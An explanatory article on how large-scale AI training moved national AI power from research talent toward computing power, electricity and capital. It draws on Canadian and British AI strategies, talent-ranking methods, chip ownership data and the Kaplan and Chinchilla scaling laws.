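# How large-scale AI training shifted national AI power from research talent to computing power, electricity and capital

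## What national AI strength is made of

Until about 2020, analysts and governments ranked countries in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by their researchers and research papers, and by that standard the United Kingdom and Canada were near the top. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* reported that the two came second and third behind the United States in a 2018 count of PhD-level AI researchers by the Montreal company Element AI. Ranking countries by their AI chips, the processors that perform AI calculations, gives a different order. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries, including the United Kingdom and Canada.

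### Making and running a model

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To set them, a computer runs the model on a batch of examples, compares its output with the correct output, nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with the next batch. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the example of GPT-3, a text model from the American company OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. They designed an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters to predict the next word, and ran it on high-performance computers for days while it learned to imitate the text.

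Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, but the requests continue for as long as people use the model. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a training cluster can need hundreds of megawatts of electricity and its demand can swing rapidly, while inference runs continuously and raises total demand over time.

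Both activities consume computing power, or compute. For a training run, compute means the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which is the number of chips times the speed of each times the running time. Leaving aside the losses from making chips work together, a thousand chips running for a hundred days do the same arithmetic as ten thousand running for ten. A country short of chips could therefore train any model, in principle, by running them for longer, but other countries would keep buying chips in the meantime. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that pace, the world would have about 36 times as much compute at the end of a three-year training run as at the start. A country that bought no chips for a year would lose about 70 percent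 of its share of the world's compute, even if it kept every chip it had.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI does this by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. China holds about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent by computing power, because it relies more on slower chips and because export controls limit what it can buy (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

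The industry measures a data centre's size by its capacity, the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because of overheads in the servers, the cluster and the building. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at up to 700 watts, so a 100 MW site can run about 70,000 of them.

Capital pays for the other inputs. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continued, the leading machine of 2030 would contain two million AI chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

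### The AI triad and the limiting input

Ben Buchanan, who wrote the CSET paper and later advised the Biden White House on AI, summarized this in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called algorithms, data and compute the AI triad. Computer scientists had long used this division, but Buchanan used it for a political purpose. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a Foreign Affairs article also from 2020, he complained that policymakers gave data and algorithms enormous attention and treated compute as a boring commodity. He thought China did well in both data and algorithms, and he saw compute as "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

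The triad of algorithms, data and compute does not list people, electricity or money separately. Researchers contribute mostly by inventing algorithms, and partly by selecting and cleaning data. Electricity powers compute. Money pays for all three, but far more of it goes to chips and buildings than to salaries. The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) uses a longer list of minerals, energy, computing hardware, networks, digital infrastructure, data, models and applications, with talent and governance affecting all of them. That list suits a government looking for its weak points. Neither list ranks the inputs or explains why one of them should matter more in 2026 than in 2018.

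A limiting input is the one whose shortage currently holds back output, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. In a hypothetical example, Country A has 100 research teams and 10,000 AI chips, while Country B has 10 teams and 200,000 chips. Each new model occupies one team and a fixed number of chips for a year.

| Chips each model needs | Models A builds in a year | A runs short of | Models B builds in a year | B runs short of |
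| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | teams | 10 | teams |
| 1,000 | 10 | chips | 10 | teams |
| 10,000 | 1 | chips | 10 | teams |

Each country has the same number of researchers and chips in every row. Only the resources needed to build a model change, and A goes from producing ten times as many models as B to a tenth as many. When a model needs 1,000 chips, one more team adds nothing in A, where 90 teams are already idle because they lack chips, but it adds one model in B. Another 1,000 chips would add one model in A and none in B.

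A country still needs researchers to build anything, but they no longer determine which country leads. In the example, B can also afford to pay a great deal to get an idle team to migrate from A, because the team builds nothing at home but could build a model a year in B.

In practice, researchers can partly substitute for chips, because a better method can cut the compute that a model needs. Suppose instead that output rose with the square root of the product of teams and chips, so that plenty of one made up for some shortage of the other. A would still gain about ten times as much from a thousand more chips as from one more team, but the extra team would no longer be useless. Much of the case for or against the importance of compute depends on how easily ideas can replace chips, which is an empirical question.

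Electricity is necessary for national AI strength but not decisive. Some developing countries have very cheap power and hope to sell compute abroad. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, calibrates a trade model to 85 countries and finds that this hope is mostly misplaced. Hardware makes up most of the cost of compute and sells at a world price, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Modest problems with regulation, financing or trust are enough to cancel the advantage of cheap power. This result comes from a model rather than trade data, but the mechanism is plausible. It does not apply where the grid has no power to spare at any price. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* points out that such regions face real barriers to running AI systems, however good their software is. The input that limits AI strength can therefore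 differ between countries in the same year.

### Four ways of having chips

Even where chips are the limiting input, a country could be said to have them because it hosts them, owns them, uses them (often without owning them) or makes them. Rankings regularly fail to distinguish between these meanings.

Comparisons of where countries' AI hardware is located depend heavily on what one counts, although location seems the simplest measure. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that University of Oxford researchers surveyed nine large cloud providers and found AI chips in 132 of their 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large data centres. These 132 regions lay in 33 countries, nine of which had only hardware suited to inference. The United States had 26 of the regions and China 22, but regions vary so much in size that similar counts do not imply similar capacity. *US dominates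 world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that China had three of the about 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which run very large data centres for their own products, for rent, or both, held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They also build abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and classifies them by operator, which is usually but not always the owner. American companies ran 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent by value of those with a reported AI use. These figures are rough because they use investment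 as a stand-in for compute. Projects accounting for 36 percent of the value also had no identifiable operator, so the American share may well be higher.

The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever in the world they store it. A government that hosts a data centre on its own soil may therefore have less authority over it than it supposes. Because location and control can differ, the term "sovereign compute" is vague. Some people use it for compute located at home, others for compute under domestic control, and others for both. The same mismatch occurs elsewhere in the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found that companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Companies with headquarters in Vietnam hold one position, while Vietnamese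 territory hosts four. The report warns that neither a headquarters nor a location in a country is enough to establish that its government has control.

Use is the hardest of the four to observe. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent nearly all the compute they use to train and run their models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes those chips to the cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling, current US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent compute outside China, subject to sanctions checks and restrictions on end use. Chinese companies can therefore use more compute than the chips in China provide, but how much more is unknown.

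Taiwan and South Korea can have great leverage over the supply of compute through manufacturing, even if they keep little of that compute for themselves. Nvidia designs the chips that provide about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, but the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all the most advanced ones (Taipei Times, 2026). TSMC also packages processors together with high-bandwidth memory, of which South Korea is a leading producer.

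Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investing companies and organisations, shows how a project can be strong in some of the four and weak in others. It is developing models for robots and industry, and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the cluster will remain exposed to US jurisdiction because Nvidia is a US company, however strong Japan is in robotics and factory data.

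### Building frontier models and using them

A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at its release. Only a few of the countries that can benefit from one can also build one. People use AI in nearly 150 countries, but two of those countries largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026).

In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan divided the American contest with China into three parts: making the best models, spreading them through the world market, and using them in national security. He thought compute helps most with the first. He worried that a country could lead at the frontier and still lose, and his precedent was the tank. Britain and France invented it in the First World War but did not know what to do with it, and Germany had worked that out by the start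 of the Second.

Other countries can benefit from AI without training their own leading models. Chinese developers give away near-frontier models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so a hospital or carmaker can adapt a good model that nobody in its country trained. Brookings argues that middle powers, states with real influence that cannot match the United States or China, should therefore avoid spending heavily on another general-purpose model. Widespread use still requires computing power for inference, either at home or rented. Users of closed models are also exposed to decisions made elsewhere. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

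### Three claims

The thesis that large-scale training shifted national AI power from researchers to computing power, electricity and capital contains three claims, and evidence for one does not settle the others.

The first is that the limiting input changed, which corresponds to moving down the rows of the table. At some point, anyone trying to build a frontier model began to gain more from additional chips than from additional researchers. This could be true even if no country had changed its place.

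The change may also have reordered countries, but only below first place, since the United States led on researchers in 2018 and leads on chips now. Some of the apparent reordering may come from how experts were counted. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, Element AI acknowledged that its count leaned towards Western, English-language sources and could miss experts in China and Japan. That bias would have made Britain and Canada look stronger by comparison.

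The third claim, that talent has become less important, is disputed. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* challenges the view that compute is the key bottleneck on progress, drawing in part on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies. The claim is also easy to overstate. Talent may explain less of the difference between countries while becoming more valuable within those that have chips, as in the invented example, where Country B is short of research teams in every row.

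## Research talent sets the rankings, 2012 to 2019

In 2012, three people at the University of Toronto built the best image-recognition system in the world using two graphics cards made for video games. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students, and Geoffrey Hinton was their professor. Their system, AlexNet, won that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and AlexNet got all five wrong on 15.3 percent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

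AlexNet is a neural network, a model that passes its input through successive layers of simple arithmetic units. A network with many layers is "deep", hence the term deep learning. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which sold for a few hundred dollars each. (GPT-3, eight years later, needed hundreds of thousands of times as much training compute.) Almost any computer science department could afford the cards in 2012, but very few had anyone who could train a deep network well. This matches the top row of the earlier hypothetical table, where the country with many research teams and few chips builds the most models.

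Compute already mattered, though. The Toronto group wrote that memory on their graphics cards and the time they were willing to wait mainly limited the size of their network, and they expected better results simply from faster chips and larger datasets. But a rival in Zurich or Beijing could buy the same cards, so hardware limited everyone's accuracy without giving any one country an advantage.

### Toronto, Montreal, Edmonton and London

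The skill was rare because neural networks had been out of fashion for most of the preceding decades. Foteini Agrafioti, who headed the Royal Bank of Canada's AI laboratory, recalled that using the term in an academic paper could end a career. "Nobody believed in it, and yet we funded it in Canada," she said in *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* (Hemmadi, 2022). The main funder was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that received federal money and started supporting AI research in 1983.

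Three groups came out of this period. Hinton's group in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal worked on deep learning. In Edmonton, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta helped develop modern reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions earn the most. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, another CIFAR fellow. Canada's standing in the field therefore depended on a few professors and their students, and any employer with enough money could try to hire them.

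Britain's best-known group was DeepMind, a London company. It combined deep networks with reinforcement learning to make AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go. It then made a version that taught itself the game and beat the original. The UK government's *Industrial Strategy Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) presented DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014, as a product of the country's leading universities and as evidence that Britain could lead the world in AI.

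### Strategies that paid for people

Canadian universities began to lose their specialists as soon as the methods worked. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old company belonging to Hinton and two of his graduate students, and other American companies then hired students and professors. University administrators and business executives lobbied Ottawa for help, according to Hemmadi. The March 2017 federal budget gave CIFAR C$125 million over five years for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the world's first national AI strategy. The strategy supported three institutes, each with a pioneer as its senior scientist: Amii in Edmonton (Sutton), Mila in Montreal (Bengio) and the Vector Institute in Toronto (Hinton).

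David McFarlane, then policy director to the innovation minister, said the government chose to fund academics because AI was "largely academic" at the time, apart from Google sorting cat videos from dog videos. The first goal on CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page was to increase the number of researchers and skilled graduates. Smith (2017), in the magazine University Affairs, wrote that the three centres would get the money in return for hiring more scientists, doing more research and training more students.

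ISED (2022), the Canadian ministry for innovation and industry, evaluated the strategy and found that C$86.5 million, or 69 percent of the total, was for research chairs, five-year awards meant to bring leading researchers to Canada or keep them there. CIFAR (2018) announced the first 29 chairs in December 2018 with C$30 million in funding, a little over C$1 million each. Holders could spend the money on graduate students, a supplement to their own salary, administration, and minor hardware and equipment. At the one institute whose spending the evaluators examined, 42 percent went to students and 40 percent to salary supplements, which left 18 percent for everything else. If that institute was typical, chairholders nationwide could have bought at most about C$16 million of equipment.

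The institutes may have bought computers from their other funds, so the whole strategy may have spent more than C$16 million on them. Still, the first phase had no budget line for compute. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* overview lists one only for the second phase, which the 2021 budget funded, at C$40 million out of C$443.8 million, or 9 percent.

Britain took a similar course a few months after Canada. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive, reviewed the British AI industry for the government and reported in October 2017. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists 18 proposals. Six are about skills, including an industry-funded Masters programme for an initial 300 students, at least 200 additional PhD places and an international fellowship scheme. Only one is about computing.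 Under that proposal, four public bodies would coordinate researchers' demand for computing capacity and negotiate on their behalf, but it includes no new machine or money.

The UK government responded in April 2018 with the AI Sector Deal, worth up to £950 million. The total is hard to interpret because up to £342 million came from existing budgets and the rest mixed new money from government, companies and universities. The largest single item was £300 million for research in data science and AI, which would have paid for both people and equipment. Spending on training is easier to identify, with £100 million from government for doctoral centres and about £60 million more expected from industry. In *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*, the digital minister promised at least 1,000 government-backed PhD places at any one time by 2025 and a doubling of visas for exceptional talent to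 2,000 a year.

The deal gave a price for only one AI computer. The UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018) announced a £10 million supercomputer at the University of Cambridge that companies could also use. Its price was about 1 percent of the deal's headline figure. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and its partners planned further supercomputers at three universities, but the deal did not state their cost, so computing's true share was somewhat higher. When ministers wrote about AI infrastructure, they generally meant broadband, mobile networks and data. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists only three pilot projects on data sharing under infrastructure. It also lists 16 doctoral centres and £46 million for fellowships among the deal's achievements.

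Both governments had good reason, on the evidence of the time, to invest in research talent. Britain planned to train 1,000 doctoral students in five years with about £100,000 of public money each, and a few people with that training had recently changed the field using hardware that one student could afford. If the governments made a mistake, it was expecting the hardware to stay that cheap.

### How analysts counted researchers

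Rankings in this period measured different things, so a country's position varied widely between them. Canadian officials and journalists preferred the figures from Element AI, which Bengio co-founded. For its 2018 report, staff searched LinkedIn for people with a PhD whose profiles mentioned AI, specific concepts such as deep learning, and experience with common AI programming tools (Python, TensorFlow or Theano). They found 22,064 people, including 9,010 in the United States, 1,861 in the United Kingdom and 1,154 in Canada.

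Canada's result was impressive mainly because its population is small. It had about 31 specialists per million people, only slightly more than the 28 per million in both the United States and Britain. In total, the United States already had nearly eight times as many specialists as Canada and three times as many as Britain and Canada combined.

The size of the pool depended heavily on the definition. A stricter Element AI search, which looked for more specialised software tools to exclude people using AI as a buzzword, found 6,138 people. A few months earlier, the Chinese internet company Tencent had put the world's AI talent at 200,000 to 300,000, according to IndustryWeek, but its estimate included people working in industry without a research degree. BetaKit reported that Element AI counted people whose PhDs dated from 2015 or earlier, to allow for work experience, while IndustryWeek reported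 that the PhDs had to date from 2015 or later.

LinkedIn's uneven coverage was a more serious problem for comparing countries. In the top ten that FactorDaily reproduced, Spain had 606 AI specialists and China had 413, a lead for Spain that few people in the field would have believed. India came tenth with 386.

Element AI's second report (2019) kept the LinkedIn search but gave more weight to published research, covering 21 leading AI conferences, up from three the year before. About 22,400 people published papers at these conferences in 2018, 19 percent more than in 2017. The LinkedIn total rose 66 percent over roughly the same period, to 36,524. A doctorate takes four or five years, so much of that increase probably came from people rewriting their profiles as AI became fashionable. This is a good reason to trust the count of published researchers more.

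Counting authors has its own gaps. The conferences were all held in English, as VentureBeat noted, and the count leaves out private-laboratory and independent researchers who do not publish at them.

MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago, tried to measure quality by looking at a single selective conference, NeurIPS, a leading venue for research on neural networks and machine learning. For the December 2019 meeting, 15,920 researchers submitted 6,614 papers and the organisers accepted 21.6 percent, according to MacroPolo's description of the sample, reproduced in *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021). MacroPolo drew accepted papers at random and traced where their authors had studied and where they worked. According to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, this produced career histories for 675 people. More than half had moved to another country after their first degree, most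 often to the United States.

A sample of this kind is a better guide to where research leaders come from than a search of online profiles. It is also the narrowest of the counts, since it covers one conference in one branch of AI. Its 675 people are spread across dozens of countries, so most countries have very few.

Stanford University's *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) introduced an online tool that compared countries on 34 indicators and let users choose which ones mattered, rather than naming a winner. The report called single rankings tempting but "notoriously tricky", and gave examples of countries that did well on one measure, such as Finland in AI education, Israel in private investment per person and Singapore in government support. Governments still wanted a ranking, and ISED later cited Canada's fifth place on the Stanford index in 2021,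 behind the United States, China, India and the United Kingdom, as a sign that the country's strategy was working.

China shows how much the choice of method mattered:

| What the count covers | China's share of the total | China's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PhD-level specialists on LinkedIn, 2018 | 2 percent | Ninth |
| Authors at 21 AI conferences in 2018, by country of employer | 11 percent | Second |
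| Sampled NeurIPS 2019 authors, by country of first degree | 29 percent | First |
| AI papers in the Scopus publication database, 2018 | 28 percent | About level with all of Europe |

The last row measures volume. After adjusting for field, American papers still had about 50 percent more citation impact than Chinese ones. The LinkedIn result, which ranked Britain second and Canada third, is the outlier. When the count used conference authors instead, China ranked ahead of both.

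Canada's position varied almost as much from one measure to another. The United States had about eight times as many specialists on LinkedIn as Canada and between eleven and twelve times as many conference authors. Among authors whose work had a notable influence on the field, the ratio was 24 to 1, or 1,095 people to 45. Yet among the most elite 2 percent of researchers, MacroPolo's figures put the United States' share at 65 percent and Canada's at 10 percent, a ratio of only 6.5 to 1, according to The Logic's *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests*. Two percent of everyone who submitted to NeurIPS in 2019 is about 320 people, so Canada's share would be roughly 30. A few researchers changing employers could alter that share substantially, and by 2022 it had fallen to 3 percent.

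The Element AI and MacroPolo counts both recorded people but not the machines they worked with. A professor with two graphics cards counted the same as an engineer with access to a Google data centre. This omission hardly mattered in 2012, but it did by 2019. By then, Perrault and colleagues had reported that the compute behind leading AI results had doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months since. That means compute went from growing about 40 percent a year to growing more than elevenfold a year.

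### Researchers leave and companies sell

The 2019 talent report also showed that Canada was losing more AI researchers than it gained. Element AI compared where each researcher had earned a PhD with where they now worked. BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* reported an outflow of 45 percent and an inflow of 33 percent. The United States had an outflow of 18 percent and an inflow of 21 percent. About 4 percent of the conference authors, some 900 people, worked in Canada. If the percentages apply to that group, the net loss was around a hundred researchers.

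Some of this outflow is to be expected in a country with good universities, because foreign students come for a doctorate and then leave. The figures also describe 2018, before the new research chairs could have had much effect. But Element AI had noticed the year before that people who trained in Canada, Britain, Germany, France or China tended to move to the United States to work.

Accenture, a consultancy working for CIFAR, got a more favourable result for Canada by using LinkedIn data to track where people with AI skills were moving. ISED cited its finding that Canada ranked fourth in the world for net migration of these people and had climbed 20 places between 2015 and 2019. This and the conference data can both be right, because LinkedIn members with AI skills include many software engineers and data scientists who never publish at conferences, and Canada could have gained them while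 losing some of its researchers. The conference data are a better guide to who could invent new methods, and Accenture's to whether Canadian companies could find staff.

The chairs seem to have helped Canada recruit and keep researchers. By March 2021 there were 105 chairs, of whom 55 counted as recruits and 50 as researchers Canada had kept. Of the 52 who answered ISED's survey, 39 had considered a similar job abroad. Members of the three institutes supervised 1,431 students and postdoctoral researchers in 2020–21, almost three times as many as in 2017–18. The evaluators cautioned that many interviewees received money from the programme, which might have biased them in its favour.

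Keeping companies was harder. The American company Google bought DNNresearch only months after AlexNet's victory, bringing in Hinton, and a year later it bought DeepMind, the strongest AI laboratory in Britain. Element AI lasted four years as an independent business. It raised C$137.5 million in 2017, a record at the time, opened offices in London, Singapore and Seoul, and published the reports that made Canada's talent famous. In November 2020 it agreed to be bought by ServiceNow, a software company in Santa Clara, California.

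Foreign companies also came to the researchers. In July 2017, DeepMind chose Edmonton for its first laboratory abroad, and that September Facebook opened a laboratory in Montreal under Joelle Pineau, a professor at McGill University. Louis Têtu, who ran the Quebec software company Coveo, objected that Canadian taxpayers were paying to train people whose work enriched foreign shareholders. He compared it to giving a foreign drug company first choice of the best molecules from a publicly funded medical institute.

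The people running the institutes disagreed, and some facts supported them. Sutton, who had moved to Canada from the United States, spent most of his time working for DeepMind, but in Edmonton, where the company employed 25 researchers who paid Canadian taxes. Cam Linke, the head of Amii, pointed out that all three pioneers were still training students, most of whom would join or start other companies nearby. Researchers at the institutes published their results, so a Canadian company could use them as freely as Google could. Garth Gibson, the head of the Vector Institute, put much of the blame on Canadian companies. They "didn't know what to do with" the discovery, he told Hemmadi, whereas the largest foreign companies did and paid accordingly.

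British ministers shared this view. The Sector Deal lists Google's planned London headquarters, with room for 7,000 staff, among the investments that showed confidence in British research. DeepMind also stayed in London after Google bought it, and an independent company probably could not have kept paying for work so far from any product.

The defenders of foreign laboratories therefore have the stronger argument on jobs and training. Their argument is weaker on control, because a country can host researchers without having any say over their projects or equipment, just as it can host a data centre it does not own. When AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it ran on AI chips that Google had designed for its own data centres. In a ranking by place of work, the people who built AlphaGo count towards Britain's total, but the chips belonged to an American company. An American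 company also controlled whether DeepMind's Edmonton laboratory stayed open, and DeepMind closed it in January 2023.

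## Scaling laws raise the cost of a leading model, 2018 to 2022

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* estimates that DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, the version of its Go program that taught itself the game, with roughly 300,000 times as much compute as the Toronto group had used for AlexNet five years earlier. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations needed for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that graphics cards achieved a third of their rated speed. The results could be wrong by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

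Faster chips explain only part of that growth. Until 2014 most leading results used one to eight graphics cards, and over the next two years they used 10 to 100. Researchers then learned to spread one training run over many more chips, including Google's TPUs, which were designed for AI. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to this and to a willingness to pay for the chips. A laboratory's spending on chips rose roughly in proportion to the number it used.

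OpenAI's growth rate for compute, a doubling every 3.4 months, came from a small set of well-known results and was too high to last. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) gives an average doubling time of six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, compute grows fourfold a year instead of elevenfold, but still a thousandfold in five years.

Richard Sutton, the reinforcement-learning pioneer in Edmonton, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (Sutton, 2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had first tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and programs that used search or learning with far more computation overtook them. Many computer-chess researchers were dismayed when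 a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed the same course 20 years later.

Sutton chose the cases, and people invented every winning method in them. He wanted researchers to work on methods that keep improving as compute grows; he was not arguing for fewer researchers. He also attributed the growth in compute to the falling cost of computation, which gives no country much of an advantage because it benefits buyers everywhere at about the same time. In its analysis, OpenAI also attributed the growth to spending, and countries differ enormously in how much they can spend.

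### The scaling laws

Neither work showed how much a model would improve with a given amount of compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Nearly all the models were transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies GPT-3 and its successors.

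Their measure of error was the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct one, averaged over many positions. A model that typically gives the correct token a 5 percent chance has a loss of about 3.

Loss fell as a power of each input. For compute, the formula is:

loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.050

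Parameters and training data have formulas of the same form with different exponents:

| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling the input | Fall in loss from ten times the input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5 percent | 16 percent |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6 percent | 20 percent |
| Compute, divided well between the two | 0.050 | 3 percent | 11 percent |

Each formula holds only while the other inputs are plentiful. If a developer enlarges the model but not the dataset, the gains shrink because data becomes the limiting input.

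The returns to compute look poor, but they were regular. Ten times the compute would raise the 5 percent in the example to about 7 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one, so a company could train a series of small models, draw a line through their losses and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in what a model can do, although the formula does not predict which new abilities will appear.

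The design of the network mattered much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed number of parameters, and loss changed by only a few percent. OpenAI acted on the results within months. In May 2020 it announced GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments.

The group also recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model, so that ten times the compute would mean about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model learns more from each token, and so needs fewer of them to reach a given loss. This favors larger models even though the table shows that loss falls faster with data than with parameters. Developers followed the advice over the next two years, building models with up to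 530 billion parameters but still training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

DeepMind's researchers in London found that the advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, they trained models of different sizes on nine fixed compute budgets, and they fitted a formula to all the results:

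loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the added loss from having too small a model and too little training data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so with fixed compute a larger model must train on less data. The best split is the one where shifting a little compute between model size and data, in either direction, would not lower the loss. The best N grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β ÷ (α + β).

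The measured α and β were nearly equal, which makes that power about one half. Ten times the compute should therefore go to a model with about 3.2 times the parameters, trained on about 3.2 times the tokens. The other two methods gave powers of 0.50 and 0.49, compared with 0.73 in the earlier work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this result that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant, at about 20 to 1, for every compute budget.

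Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to how the OpenAI group had scheduled its training runs. Developers usually shrink the size of each adjustment to the parameters as training proceeds, and the OpenAI group had used one timetable for runs of every length. The losses it measured partway through a long timetable were therefore higher than a short run with a timetable matched to its length would have given. The OpenAI group had also relied on smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

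DeepMind then tested its rule by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. It also cost about a quarter as much to run as Gopher. DeepMind made only this one comparison at full scale, but others have since found much the same rule for dividing compute. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, the best number of tokens per parameter depends on the quality of the data.

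Researchers in Edmonton and London, two of the places that had made Canada and Britain strong in AI, thus helped to establish a rule that favoured whoever owned the most machines. DeepMind could establish it because its parent company, Google, supplied the TPUs to test the prediction, which took a training run as large as Gopher's. Few universities could have checked the result.

### GPT-3 in chip-years

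The formulas make it possible to work out a model's training compute from two numbers. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

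For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Under the later rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have been better used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. At a third of that speed, one H100 performs about 10^22 operations in a year and would take about 31 years to train GPT-3. A thousand H100s could do it in 11 days. The H100 did not exist until 2022, so OpenAI needed many more chips in practice.

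| Model | Year | Where its developers worked | Training compute (operations) | Time on one H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2012 | Canada | 5 × 10^17 | 26 minutes |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Britain, for Google | 1.5 × 10^23 | 15 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | United States | 3.15 × 10^23 | 31 years |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | Britain, for Google | 5.8 × 10^23 | 56 years |
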